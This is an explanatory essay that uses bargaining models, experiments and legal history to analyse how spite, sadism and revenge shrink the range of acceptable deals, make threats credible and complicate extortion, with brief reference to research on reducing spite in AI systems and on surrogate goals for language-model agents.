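# Spite, sadism and malevolence as causes of destructive bargaining

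## Spite, sadism, revenge and the basics of bargaining

Spite is a wish to see other people fail to get what they want, held for its own sake and sometimes strong enough that a person will accept a loss to satisfy it. A well-known example is a fence in San Francisco. In 1876 the railway magnate Charles Crocker began a mansion on Nob Hill, on a block he owned except for one small lot, which belonged to an undertaker, Nicholas Yung. When Yung turned down his offer, Crocker spent $3,000 (something like $70,000 today) on a 30-foot board fence around three sides of Yung's home, according to KQED's local history series *Boomtown Memories*. Another KQED article gives the height as 40 feet and adds that Yung had asked for $12,000, which Crocker refused to pay. Yung eventually moved his house to another street but kept the empty lot, and the fence stayed up around it. Both men had died by 1904, when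 Yung's children sold the lot and Crocker's children pulled the fence down.

Crocker was $3,000 poorer and still did not have the lot, while Yung had lost his daylight and gained nothing. The fence looks like spite, but it could also have been a hard bargaining tactic by someone who cared only about the land and walled in his neighbour to make him sell. A fence around a vacant lot is harder to explain that way, though not impossible.

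Courts have had to separate these motives. An 1887 Massachusetts law let people sue over fences that were unnecessarily taller than six feet and built maliciously to annoy a neighbour. According to American Heritage, the defendant in the 1889 test case, *Rideout v. Knox*, said that he loved vines and had built his eleven-foot fence as a trellis. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge on the state's highest court, held that malevolence had to be the dominant motive, one "without which the fence would not have been built". Someone who enjoys annoying his neighbour but would have built the fence anyway is not liable. The test is still in use. In a 2019 case, a Maine court found that a woman with a dense new row of pines could have had her privacy with fewer trees, and ordered her to take out every other one.

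### What the words mean

Holmes's question (would the act still go ahead without the pleasure of harming?) is close to the definition that researchers on conflict between AI systems have settled on. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if it is intrinsically motivated, at least under some conditions, to frustrate other agents' preferences. "Intrinsically" means that the agent wants to frustrate them for its own sake.

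The phrase "at least under some conditions" covers motives that range from rare to very common. A few people may want everybody else to lose, but Macé and colleagues consider this rare in humans. Vengefulness, an intrinsic wish to harm those seen as having done wrong, is very common. Hostility to a group, which is a wish to harm anyone who belongs to it, falls between the two, and they think it played a large part in past genocides and war crimes. Retributivism is closely related to vengefulness, but it is a moral view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that their suffering is good in itself. Someone can hold this view calmly about strangers, without bearing a grudge.

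Other disciplines count an act as spite only if it also harms the actor. Biologists use the word for behaviour that lowers the fitness of both actor and recipient, whatever the motive. The psychologists Marcus, Zeigler-Hill and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Spite and the Measurement of Spitefulness*, also require some harm to the actor, because otherwise spite would blur into ordinary selfishness, aggression and sadism. That is a sensible rule for a questionnaire, but it oddly implies that a person who would gladly harm a stranger stops being spiteful when they can do it at no loss to themselves. Kimbrough and Reiss (2012), in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, ran an experiment in which people could harm others at no loss to themselves and without the victim being able to tell that the harm was deliberate, and they called the result spite. If spite is a preference,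 a person's willingness to accept a loss in order to harm someone is good evidence of spite, but not part of its definition.

Sadism is taking pleasure in another's suffering. *Sadism* (Foulkes, 2019), a review of the psychological research, uses this definition but notes that some researchers would add a desire for power. Everyday sadism is sadism in the general population, outside clinical and criminal cases. *Understanding Sadism* (Buhler, 2025) defines sadism more broadly, as any intrinsic preference for more suffering, with or without pleasure. This definition includes someone who wants a criminal to suffer but feels little when it happens, who would be a retributivist rather than a sadist under the narrower definition.

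Sadism and spite often go together, since most people suffer when their plans fail. They differ when the victim doesn't know about the failure. If a man's life's work collapses the day after he dies, a spiteful enemy is satisfied, but a sadistic one isn't, because the man never suffered from the collapse.

Malevolence is a broader term that covers a cluster of personality traits that dispose someone to harm others. Sadism is one of them. Foulkes describes the others as psychopathy (antisocial behaviour and a lack of empathy), Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate and exploit) and narcissism (grandiosity and self-importance). A malevolent person need not be spiteful. A pure Machiavellian, for example, harms people because they are in the way, and would take the same gain without the harm if someone offered it. Such a person is ruthlessly self-interested and responds to incentives in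 a way that a spiteful person does not.

### Three hard cases

A shopkeeper who prosecutes every shoplifter, at a cost far above the value of the goods, may only want to deter the next thief. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (Watson, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes punishment, which uses harm to change behaviour, from spite, in which harm is the end. If the shop were closing for good and nobody would ever hear of the prosecution, dropping the case would show that she had wanted to deter thieves, while pressing on would show that she was vengeful, or perhaps a retributivist.

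Watson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two animal experiments. Chimpanzees were most likely to take away a partner's food after the partner had stolen from them, which looks like punishment. Capuchin monkeys took it away whenever the partner had more, regardless of how the partner got it, which looks like spite. Both interpretations are uncertain, because the chimpanzees could have wanted revenge without trying to deter future theft, and the capuchins could have been envious.

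The second case is envy, which is pain at somebody else's advantage. It can be relieved by levelling the other person down or by catching up. In an old Russian joke retold by the magazine Reason (2002), a peasant with one cow hates his neighbour for having two. A sorcerer offers him a wish, and he asks for one of the neighbour's cows to die. He is spiteful as well as envious because he could have asked for a second cow instead. Even so, his wish leaves the two men equal, and his ill will may stop there. In a folk tale from Literary Hub's *On Spite*, a man is granted a wish but told that his hated neighbour will receive double. He asks to be blind in one eye, so that the neighbour will be blind in both. This wish goes well past equality, and the man harms himself to get it. Spite and envy tend to occur in the same people. *Spitefulness and envy* (Zeigler-Hill, Vonk and colleagues, 2025) found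 that spitefulness was linked above all to malicious envy.

An interrogator who tortures only until he gets information is using pain as a tool, which is monstrous but neither spiteful nor sadistic. Buhler points to criminals who devise elaborate torments for strangers they intend to kill. These criminals gain no information, deter nobody and have nothing to avenge. Sadism seems the obvious explanation, but they may instead want domination and treat the victim's pain merely as a sign that they have it. Foulkes doubts that anyone can fully separate the two motives, because a person who seeks power over others may do so for the pleasure of it. The distinction could still matter for bargaining, because submission without pain might satisfy someone who wants domination but will not satisfy a sadist.

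### Putting a number on spite

The simplest formal model gives an agent's utility as

U₁ = m₁ − αm₂

where m₁ and m₂ are the material payoffs of agents 1 and 2, meaning what each receives in resources or wellbeing before any concern for the other enters. The number α is the spite weight. It says how much agent 1 values each unit that agent 2 loses, and so also the most that agent 1 would pay to destroy one.

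With α = 0, the agent is indifferent to what the other gets. With α = 0.5, he will give up to 50 cents to cost the other a dollar. With α = 1, he cares only about the gap between them. Marcus and colleagues mention an example from game theory in which a spiteful player would rather get $4 while the other gets $1 than have both get $5. The table shows agent 1's utility for those two outcomes and for one in which nobody gets anything.

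| Outcome | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both get $5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Agent 1 gets $4, agent 2 gets $1 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Both get nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Agent 1's preference switches from the equal split to the unequal one at α = 0.25. At α = 1, agent 1 is indifferent between both agents having $5 and both having nothing.

The economist Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, uses the same model with the sign reversed, so that a positive weight means altruism and a negative one "envy or spite". He traces the weight back to Edgeworth's "coefficient of effective sympathy" of 1881. The formula does not distinguish envy from spite. It also keeps α fixed, whatever the other agent has done or intends to do, so it cannot represent revenge. *An experimental investigation on the dark side of emotions and its aftereffects* adds revenge by splitting the motive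 in two. In that model, a player who can destroy part of a partner's money gets a satisfaction S from destroying it whatever the partner does, plus a further amount R multiplied by the probability p that the partner is about to do the same to him. If destruction costs c, he goes ahead when S + Rp is greater than c. A purely vengeful player has S = 0, so he does not destroy the money of a partner he trusts.

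### Deals, vetoes and two standard games

Bargaining theory starts from the disagreement outcome, which is what happens if the talks fail. A deal has to leave both sides better off than that. The real figures are lost, but suppose Yung would have sold for anything above $8,000 and the lot was worth $11,000 to Crocker. Both men would then be better off with a sale at any price between those two figures, which is the bargaining range. If Yung's minimum had been $12,000, the range would have been empty, and walking away would have been the right result for two self-interested men. The fence went further than walking away, because it made the disagreement outcome worse for both of them.

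Experimenters study all this with two simple games. In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. The division stands if she accepts, but neither player gets anything if she rejects it. A responder who cares only about money should take any positive offer, since the disagreement outcome is zero.

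Marcus and colleagues describe a variant by Pillutla and Murnighan (1996) in which responders kept a small fallback payment if they refused an offer. Over a third of responders turned down $2 out of $20 when they had a fallback of $1 and believed that the proposer knew it, giving up a dollar to stop the proposer from getting $18. Marcus and colleagues count this as spite. It fits the formula, but only a little spite is needed. Accepting is worth 2 − 18α and rejecting is worth 1, so a responder will refuse if α is above one-eighteenth, or about six cents on the dollar. Responders were also angriest, and refused most often, when they thought the proposer knew their fallback. The proposer's knowledge doesn't change anyone's payoff, so a fixed α cannot explain this effect. Resentment at being knowingly exploited can explain it, which makes at least some of the refusals look like revenge for an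 insult.

In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other has no veto, so a generous dictator cannot be acting from fear of rejection. The standard version is good at detecting kindness but cannot detect spite, because a selfish dictator and a spiteful one both keep everything. Telling them apart requires giving the dictator a way to reduce the other player's payoff. Watson and colleagues let 346 online participants spend up to 10 points, each of which added 3 points to a partner's score or took 3 away. Under the formula, only someone with α above one-third would spend points to lower a partner's score. Participants tended towards altruism overall, which is a useful baseline because many experiments on spite offer no way to be kind.

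### Two senses of "negative-sum"

People call a conflict negative-sum in two senses, and when the parties are spiteful, a conflict can be negative-sum in one sense but not the other. In the material sense, the parties end up with less in total than they had or could have had, depending on the stated baseline. Marcus and colleagues cite a description of divorce negotiations as a negative-sum game in which the couple, out of spite, "diminish or destroy" the value of what they are dividing. In the other sense, both sides end up worse off by their own preferences.

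In the table, moving from $5 each to $4 for agent 1 and $1 for agent 2 halves the material total. But if agent 1 has α = 0.5, his utility rises from 2.5 to 3.5, so he is pleased with the result. Crocker may have felt the same about his $3,000. Only agent 2 is worse off by his own preferences. As Macé and colleagues observe, a conflict that destroys both sides' resources seems less bad to a spiteful agent than to a selfish one.

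If both agents have α = 1, their utilities are m₁ − m₂ and m₂ − m₁, which always add up to zero. No outcome can then be worse for both of them than another, and no deal can make both better off. Their conflict could destroy everything they own without being negative-sum in the preference sense. The material sense is therefore more useful for measuring damage, provided that the baseline is clear, but the preference sense is still needed to predict whether the parties will want to stop.

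*Convergence and Compromise*, a Forethought essay by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers what might happen in the long-term future if people never come to agree about what is valuable, and finds some hope in trade between groups with different values. In one of its examples, people with common-sense ideas of a good society take the Milky Way, and total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, take all the other reachable galaxies. Each group gets nearly everything it wanted. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry most about threats to such bargains, and the person making the threat in their example is merely indifferent to the harm. The bargain over the galaxies also depends on neither group minding the other's success, which the essay doesn't mention. If one group had a positive α, it would count every galaxy that went to the other as a loss.

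## How spite narrows the range of deals both sides accept

A spiteful negotiator is harder to satisfy than a selfish one, but it takes a lot of spite to rule out a deal altogether. We can calculate how much from a standard model of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why wars happen between leaders who know that fighting will harm both sides. The two sides could agree in advance to terms similar to those a war would produce, and both would avoid the harm.

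### Fearon's model

Two sides dispute a prize worth 1, such as a piece of territory. If they fight, side 1 wins the whole prize with probability p, and otherwise side 2 wins it. Fighting costs side 1 c₁ and side 2 c₂, measured in units of the prize. The disagreement outcome is therefore an average payoff of p − c₁ for side 1 and 1 − p − c₂ for side 2.

A deal gives side 1 a share x and leaves 1 − x for side 2. Side 1 prefers any x above p − c₁ to war, and side 2 prefers any x below p + c₂. The bargaining range lies between these two figures, and its length is c₁ + c₂, the total a war would waste. In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100, and either can choose to fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each, and both do better with any split that gives the first person between $31 and $69.

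The argument needs three assumptions. There must be one true value of p, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Neither side can have a taste for gambling, meaning that it prefers an even chance of the whole prize to a certain half. And the prize must be divisible into any fractions. Fearon thinks that all three usually hold, and he traces war between rational leaders mainly to two other problems. Either leaders have private information about their strength or resolve and a motive to misrepresent it, or they cannot commit to keeping a deal.

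He also mentions in passing that if states enjoy fighting for its own sake, "as a consumption good", the argument that war is wasteful fails. Spite is similar, but a spiteful side enjoys the other side's losses, and fighting is only one way to cause them.

### Adding spite to the model

Fearon's states are selfish, but making them spiteful takes only a few lines of algebra. Side 1 has the utility U₁ = m₁ − αm₂, as before, and side 2 has U₂ = m₂ − βm₁, where β is its own spite weight. For side 1, the two options are then worth:

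Deal: x − α(1 − x) = (1 + α)x − α

War: (p − c₁) − α(1 − p − c₂) = (1 + α)p − α − (c₁ − αc₂)

Side 1 prefers the deal when the first line is larger than the second, which means when

x > p − (c₁ − αc₂)/(1 + α)

The same steps for side 2 give

x < p + (c₂ − βc₁)/(1 + β)

The length of the bargaining range is the gap between these limits. Over a common denominator, most of the cross terms cancel, which leaves

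(c₁ + c₂)(1 − αβ) / ((1 + α)(1 + β))

The table applies the formula to an even contest, with p = 0.5 and costs of 0.1 on each side.

| α | β | Least side 1 accepts | Most side 2 concedes | Length of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.467 | 0.533 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.52 | 0.48 | none |

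When both sides have a spite weight of 0.5, two-thirds of the range disappears, but an even split is still better for both than war. As long as αβ is below 1, the formula gives a range of positive length whatever the odds and costs of war. So if the three assumptions hold, moderate spite alone does not cause war between sides that know each other's preferences.

One side can easily prefer fighting to a split that matches the odds. Side 1 does so whenever αc₂ is greater than c₁, meaning that it values the harm war does to side 2 more than it minds the harm to itself. Side 2 then has a strong reason to avoid war and can offer side 1 a bit more of the prize, though the offer must grow as α rises. The problem arises when both sides prefer to fight. Side 1 does when α is greater than c₁/c₂, and side 2 does when β is greater than c₂/c₁. Both conditions can hold only if αβ is greater than 1.

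Macé and colleagues describe in words the two effects that appear in side 1's limit. The numerator, c₁ − αc₂, is the felt cost of war, which falls as α rises. The denominator, 1 + α, is the gap between winning the whole prize and losing it, which grows with spite because the winner also enjoys the loser getting nothing. If each side's cost is 0.1, raising α from 0 to 0.5 reduces the felt cost from 0.1 to 0.05 and widens the gap from 1 to 1.5.

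Macé and colleagues do not think these effects make conflict inevitable. In their account, costly conflict arises because each agent is unsure how the other will bargain and has to choose between asking for more and running less risk. Spite makes agents more willing to take that risk.

### When one side does not know how spiteful the other is

In one version of Fearon's model, one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand without knowing the other's costs of fighting. If the demanding side's own costs are small enough, its best demand always carries some risk of war. Uncertainty about spite has the same effect, since spite also changes the least a side will accept.

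Suppose that side 2 is selfish and makes one final offer. The odds and costs are those in the table. Side 2 believes that side 1 has α = 1 with probability 0.3 and is otherwise selfish. A selfish side 1 will take 0.4, but a fully spiteful one will fight for anything less than 0.5. (Assume that a side accepts when it is indifferent.) Side 2 has two sensible choices:

- It can offer 0.5, which side 1 accepts in either case, and keep 0.5 for certain.
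- It can offer 0.4. With probability 0.7 side 1 accepts and side 2 keeps 0.6. With probability 0.3 there is a war, which is worth 0.4 to side 2. The average is 0.54.

The second choice is better for side 2, so it offers 0.4 and war follows in 30% of cases. Each of these wars wastes 0.2 of the prize, although giving side 1 any share between 0.5 and 0.6 would have left both sides better off by their own preferences. The result also holds when spite is weaker. If the spiteful type has α = 0.5, it will accept 0.467, so a safe offer leaves side 2 with 0.533, slightly less than the 0.54 it expects from offering 0.4.

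Spite in the side making the offer also raises the risk of war. A selfish side 2 gambles on the low offer only if it thinks the chance of meeting a fully spiteful opponent is below 50%. A moderately spiteful side 2 (β = 0.5) gambles at any chance below 75%, because a failed offer hurts it less and a successful one pleases it more. If the chance is 60%, a selfish side 2 makes the safe offer and always avoids war, while a moderately spiteful one makes the low offer and fights in 60% of cases. This is the mechanism Macé and colleagues have in mind.

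They add that spite does not by definition raise the expected costs of conflict, and the example supports this. Suppose side 2 is selfish again, and the probability that side 1 is fully spiteful rises from 0.3 to 0.6. Side 2 switches to the safe offer, and the risk of war falls from 30% to zero, because side 2 knows that spite is more likely and gives way. The most dangerous case is one where spite is common enough to cause many wars but too rare for side 2 to make the safe offer.

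The safe offer also benefits a selfish side 1, which receives 0.5 though it would have accepted 0.4. Macé and colleagues, who propose training AI systems to be less spiteful, raise the corresponding worry that rivals might offer worse deals to a system they see as less spiteful. They expect this effect to be small because the rivals may know little about what shapes the system's preferences, or may already have committed to a way of bargaining.

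Fearon argues that side 2 can't solve this problem just by asking side 1 whether it is spiteful. A selfish side 1 would also say yes to get a better offer, so side 2 would learn nothing from the reply. He gives an example of the same problem from July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had written three days earlier that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a side has to do something that a less determined side would not want to copy, such as mobilising troops, which can itself increase the risk of war.

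### When both sides prefer destruction

Once αβ is greater than 1, the least that side 1 will accept is more than the most that side 2 will concede. In the last row of the table, with both weights at 1.5, an even split is worth 0.5 − 1.5 × 0.5 = −0.25 to each side. War leaves each with 0.4 on average, which is worth 0.4 − 1.5 × 0.4 = −0.2, so both prefer war. They would prefer a more destructive war, because each would be at zero if neither had anything left.

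This war is negative-sum in material payoffs, because it turns a prize worth 1 into 0.8. It is still an improvement by the two sides' own preferences, so bargaining has not failed. The usual remedies for failed bargaining, such as a trusted mediator, better intelligence about the other side or a treaty with inspections, would not work here. They help people find and keep a deal that both want, but no such deal exists. An outsider who wanted to prevent the war would have to change what the two sides want or take away their means of fighting.

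When αβ is exactly 1, the two sides' interests are directly opposed. With α = 2 and β = 0.5, for example, U₁ = m₁ − 2m₂ and U₂ = m₂ − 0.5m₁, so U₂ is always −0.5 times U₁. Klumpp and Mialon (2013), in *On Hatred*, reach the same threshold in different notation. They give each player a hate weight λ, between 0 and 1, on the other's losses and a weight of 1 − λ on the player's own gains. When λ₁ + λ₂ = 1, which is equivalent to αβ = 1, any two-player game becomes zero-sum, however much the players would have had in common if they were selfish.

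One of their special cases is a player with λ = 1, who cares only about the other's losses. A single such player makes the game zero-sum even if the other is selfish. This case corresponds to the limit as α grows without bound. With β = 0, the bargaining range has length (c₁ + c₂)/(1 + α), which shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. So a very hateful side and a selfish one still have a deal available in theory, though the selfish side may gain almost nothing from it.

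### Caring about the other's utility

So far each side has cared about what the other receives. But the definition of spite is about frustrating what others want, so it may be more natural to let each side care about the other's utility, including whatever pleasure the other takes in spite. Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Affective interdependence and welfare*, study preferences of this kind. In the two-person case with spite on both sides, the utilities are

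U₁ = m₁ − αU₂ and U₂ = m₂ − βU₁

Putting the second equation into the first gives U₁ = m₁ − αm₂ + αβU₁, and therefore

U₁ = (m₁ − αm₂)/(1 − αβ)

If αβ is below 1, this utility is the earlier one multiplied by a positive number, so the agent ranks all outcomes and gambles as before and the bargaining range does not change.

When αβ is greater than 1, the material version still describes coherent, if unpleasant, preferences. In the utility version, the denominator turns negative, so side 1's utility appears to fall when it gains something. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, give an example with affection in place of spite, in which two people each add twice the other's utility to their own payoff. The equations have one solution, in which both people are worse off whenever either receives more. Ray and Vohra call this solution absurd. A similar problem arises with spite weights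 of 2. An extra unit for side 1 raises its utility by 1, which lowers side 2's by 2, which raises side 1's by 4, and so on without end. The formula describes sensible preferences only if these successive effects shrink toward zero, which requires αβ to be below 1.

Both papers also prove that if the echoes die away, every equilibrium is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome would be better for one person without being worse for another. Heifetz and colleagues show this for mutual spite as well as for mutual affection. The theorem covers only situations in which nobody's actions affect anyone else except through people's feelings about each other's utility. In the example from Heifetz and colleagues, each person does whatever is best for his own material payoff, as a selfish person would, because spite gives him no means of hurting the other. An army is such a means, so the theorem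 does not show that spiteful agents avoid wasteful wars.

### When the sides choose how hard to fight

Fearon's model takes the costs of war as given. Klumpp and Mialon instead let each side choose its effort in a contest where its chance of winning is its share of the total effort. A side that hates more always fights harder. Its rival's response depends on which side is stronger, meaning which one gives up less for the same effort. As long as the weaker side's hatred does not outweigh its disadvantage, the stronger side puts in more effort against a more hateful opponent, and the weaker side puts in less.

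Suppose that, in their solution, effort costs the weaker side twice as much as the stronger side. If both sides are selfish, the contest uses up 0.44 of the prize. This share rises to 0.47 if only the stronger side has a spite weight of 0.5, to 0.61 if only the weaker side does, and to 0.67 if both do. Spite therefore makes this kind of war more destructive as well as more acceptable. Because a deal then saves more, the added destruction partly offsets the narrowing of the bargaining range. Mutual spite of 0.5 halves the range in this contest, whereas it removed two-thirds of the range with fixed costs.

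Milchtaich asks more generally whether everyone in a group ends up materially worse off when they all become equally more spiteful. The answer depends on whether the equilibrium is stable, which roughly means that if the players drift slightly away from it, their incentives push them back. At a stable equilibrium, a small increase in everyone's spite never raises material payoffs, and a small increase in altruism never lowers them. The effects are reversed at what he calls a definitely unstable equilibrium.

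His example is two firms that make the same product and choose how much to produce. Extra output lowers the price and so hurts the rival, so a spiteful firm produces more than a selfish one would in the same position. His demand curve gives two equilibria. At the stable one, output is low and profits are high, and mutual spite leads both firms to produce more and earn less. At the unstable one, output is high, and each firm's best output rises more than one-for-one with its rival's. Spite raises each firm's best output for any given output of its rival, so the two firms' choices can match again only at a lower level of output, where both earn higher profits.

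This is more a curiosity than a defence of spite. Milchtaich shows that it cannot happen in such a market if total revenue is a concave function of total output, meaning that each extra unit sold adds less revenue than the one before. It is also hard to see why firms would stay at an equilibrium when their own incentives push them away from it. But stability can be defined in different ways, and Milchtaich finds that an equilibrium can be stable under the replicator dynamics, a standard model of how strategies spread through a population, even when more altruism makes everybody worse off there.

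Some of his results also require spite weights below 1. For two players with equal weights, this is the αβ = 1 threshold again.

### Where the result breaks down

The formula for the bargaining range assumes that the sides can divide the prize as finely as they like. Spite makes this assumption more important, because a narrower range is less likely to contain one of the available splits. Suppose that p is 0.45, costs are 0.1 each, and the prize can only be split into tenths. Selfish sides could agree on 0.4 or 0.5. If both have spite weights of 0.5, the range runs from 0.417 to 0.483, and neither split falls inside it.

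Fearon doubts that many disputes are truly indivisible, because states can add side payments, link issues, take turns or draw lots. He mentions Mafia bosses who avoided a war between families by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues against Fearon that a bargaining range exists even when the issue is indivisible. A lottery would also work for the spiteful sides in the example, because with linear utility a 45% chance of the whole prize is worth as much to them as 45% of it. But the loser would have to honour the result, and some people refuse on principle to trade a sacred value.

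Spite causes a different problem when side 1 is strong and war would be ruinous for side 2. Take p = 0.9, c₁ = 0.1 and c₂ = 0.6, with α = 0.5 and a selfish side 2. Here αβ is zero, and the formula gives a wide range of deals. But total surrender is worth 1 to side 1, while war is worth 0.8 − 0.5 × (−0.5) = 1.05. Side 1 would rather fight than receive the entire prize, because surrender would spare side 2 the costs of the war. A deal exists only if side 2 can hand over something beyond the prize. This cannot happen when both sides are selfish, because a selfish side would always take the whole prize over fighting for it. So when the prize is all the sides can trade, even fairly moderate spite on one side can lead to war under full information.

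Linear utility also matters, because it implies that a spiteful side gets the same satisfaction from each unit the other loses. That isn't true of someone who mainly wants to see the enemy completely beaten. Suppose that, in the even contest from the table, side 1 has no other spite but would get an extra satisfaction s from leaving side 2 with no share of the prize. War gives it an even chance of this, so it needs at least 0.4 + 0.5s to accept a compromise. Side 2, which is selfish, will concede at most 0.6. If s is more than 0.4, no deal is possible, even though only one side is spiteful and both are fully informed. In effect, the desire for total victory makes side 1 risk-seeking. Fearon thought that few leaders have had such a taste for risk, and named Hitler as a possible exception.

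Finally, a model with a fixed spite weight cannot represent objections to the deal itself. Lehmann, in *Fairness preferences as a cause of inefficient war*, models a nation that an enemy has challenged, for example with a terrorist attack. Its leader, who wants to be re-elected, can buy the enemy off or hunt it down. Some voters feel strongly that paying would reward someone who deserves punishment. In this model, war can break out even when the peaceful solution is ten times cheaper. A larger offer to the enemy would not help, because the voters object to the payment itself.

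## Why cruel preferences make threats credible and restraint costly to buy

War hurts both sides in Fearon's model, but many threats put only one side in serious danger. Tobias Baumann, who writes about preventing large-scale suffering, gives an example in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice owns a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, but pressing it would cost her $500. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

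If Alice is selfish, Bob has good reason to ignore her threat, because once he has refused, pressing the button would cost her $500 and bring her nothing. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) shows that a threat like this cannot extract any money if the threatener has no way to commit to carrying it out. A selfish extortionist therefore needs a commitment device, such as a reputation for ruthlessness that she would lose by backing down.

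Suppose Alice enjoys Bob's losses and threatens to press a button that would harm him. If the harm to Bob is h, the cost to her is k, and α is the value she places on each dollar he loses, pressing the button changes her utility by αh − k. Her threat is credible when αh is greater than k, because she then wants to press the button anyway. If h is $10,000 and k is $500, any α above 0.05 is enough. The same calculation applies to a sadist if h measures Bob's suffering and α measures the pleasure she takes in each unit of it.

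Baumann's rule of thumb is that extortion works well only under three conditions, all of which hold in the example:

- The threatener would gain more from a payment than she would lose by carrying out the threat ($1,000 against $500, a ratio of 2).
- Paying costs the victim less than it saves him ($1,000 against $9,000, a ratio of 0.11).
- The threat would harm the victim more than the threatener ($10,000 against $500, a ratio of 20).

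He thinks extortion becomes infeasible if even one of them fails. During the Cold War, for example, neither superpower could sensibly demand money under threat of a nuclear strike, because the other could strike back and the threatener had too much to lose.

These ratios are calculated with carrying out the threat as a loss for the threatener, and a little spite shrinks that loss. At α = 0.04, pressing the button feels to Alice like losing $100 instead of $500, and the first ratio rises from 2 to above 10. At α = 0.05 the loss disappears, and beyond that the first and third conditions no longer restrain her.

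Spite can also be temporary. *Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) models anger as a spite weight that applies only when people do worse than they expected. In one version of the game, the first player can take $7 and leave the second $13, or grab $17 and leave him $3. If she grabs, he can accept the $3 or destroy everything. A selfish player would accept, but a player who expected $13 is angry and destroys the money if his spite weight exceeds 3/17, or about 0.18. Threatening her beforehand can make him angrier if she grabs, because he then expects her to heed the threat.

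The experiment had 294 participants, some of whom could send a message before the first player chose. In the basic version of the game, second players punished 43% of grabs after sending a threat and 18% after sending any other message. First players also shared more often after a threat (66% against 46%). Participants chose whether to threaten, so some may have threatened because they already meant to punish. The punishment gap remained when Dufwenberg, Li and Smith's analysis controlled for differences between individuals, but that does not rule out the same person planning to punish in some rounds and not in others.

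### The price of restraint

Suppose the victim offers a payment T in return for being left alone. The threatener gains T, and she also enjoys the victim being T poorer, so the payment is worth (1 + α)T to her. Doing the harm is worth αh − k. She prefers the payment when

(1 + α)T > αh − k

so the smallest payment that buys restraint, leaving her exactly indifferent, is

T = (αh − k)/(1 + α)

Take a harm that is as bad for the victim as losing $100 and costs the threatener $10.

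| α | Value of doing the harm | Smallest payment that buys restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$10 | none needed |
| 0.5 | $40 | $26.70 |
| 1 | $90 | $45 |
| 2 | $190 | $63.30 |
| 10 | $990 | $90 |

The price rises with α but never reaches $100, so a selfish victim who can afford it can always offer a deal. At α = 0.5, both sides prefer any payment between $26.70 and $100 to the harm. This range has width (h + k)/(1 + α), as in the earlier result for a spiteful side facing a selfish one.

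The threatener accepts such a low price only because she also values the victim's loss of the money. If a charity she did not care about paid on his behalf, she would want the full $40. A sadist who enjoys the victim's pain but not his financial loss would also want the full $40.

At the minimum price, the victim is $73.30 better off than if he had refused, but $26.70 worse off than if the sadist had never existed. Whether this counts as extortion depends on which comparison matters. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann defines positive-sum trade as a change that makes both parties better off than the default. He suggests that the default might be whatever each would have done to maximise their own utility. A sadist with αh above k maximises her utility by hurting the victim, so by this standard paying her to stop is an ordinary trade. This seems like a good reason to use a default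 that does not depend on the threatener's tastes, such as leaving the victim alone.

### When the victim cannot buy restraint

A victim threatened with a loss of property can always afford the minimum price, because that price is less than the loss and he cannot lose more than he owns. But torture can be worse than losing everything, so the minimum price can be more than the victim has. For example, a victim with $20 cannot meet a price of $26.70. If the harm and its cost shrink in proportion, his $20 could still buy a 75% reduction, but someone with nothing cannot buy any.

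A victim who does not know α may also misjudge how much to offer, and he faces the same gamble as the side making a final offer in the war model. For example, if α might be either 0.5 or 2, offering $26.70 is better for him on average than offering $63.30 as long as he thinks the chance of the crueller type is below 50%. Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that a threatener may have private information about her own costs, which makes k as hard to judge as α.

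A victim who knows the price may still not trust the threatener to keep her side of the bargain. A selfish extortionist has no reason to do the harm once she has been paid, although she may come back for more. In *Blackmail*, Leppamaki (2025) models that problem and finds that the blackmailer can still extract a predictable sum. A sadist is less trustworthy because she values the harm as much after the payment as before it.

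Shavell and Spier's result for threats that benefit the threatener applies to a threatener who enjoys doing harm. If the dealings have a known last round, she will do the harm in that round whatever she has received, so the victim has no reason to pay then. With no payment to expect in the last round, she has no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The victim therefore pays nothing, and she carries out the threat. If there is no known last round, he can pay in instalments, and she holds back because she expects the next one.

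Mistrust need not add much to the victim's cost. If both people discount future money by 5% a year, a sadist with α = 0.5 will hold back for about $1.40 a year. Those payments are worth about $28 today, compared with $26.70 for a single payment to someone the victim trusts. However, Shavell and Spier assume that the threatener can carry out the threat only once. That assumption fits exposing a secret better than it fits violence, which a sadist can repeat.

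Some sadists may not want money, or may already have more than they can use. If nothing is worth as much to them as real suffering, no payment will work. This also limits surrogate goals. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann suggests that agents adopt an extra, "meaningless" goal, in the hope that threats will target it instead of what they originally cared about. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried this with language-model agents in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. In their example, Bob tells his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on negative ads about his business. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way, and Bob is unharmed if she carries out the threat.

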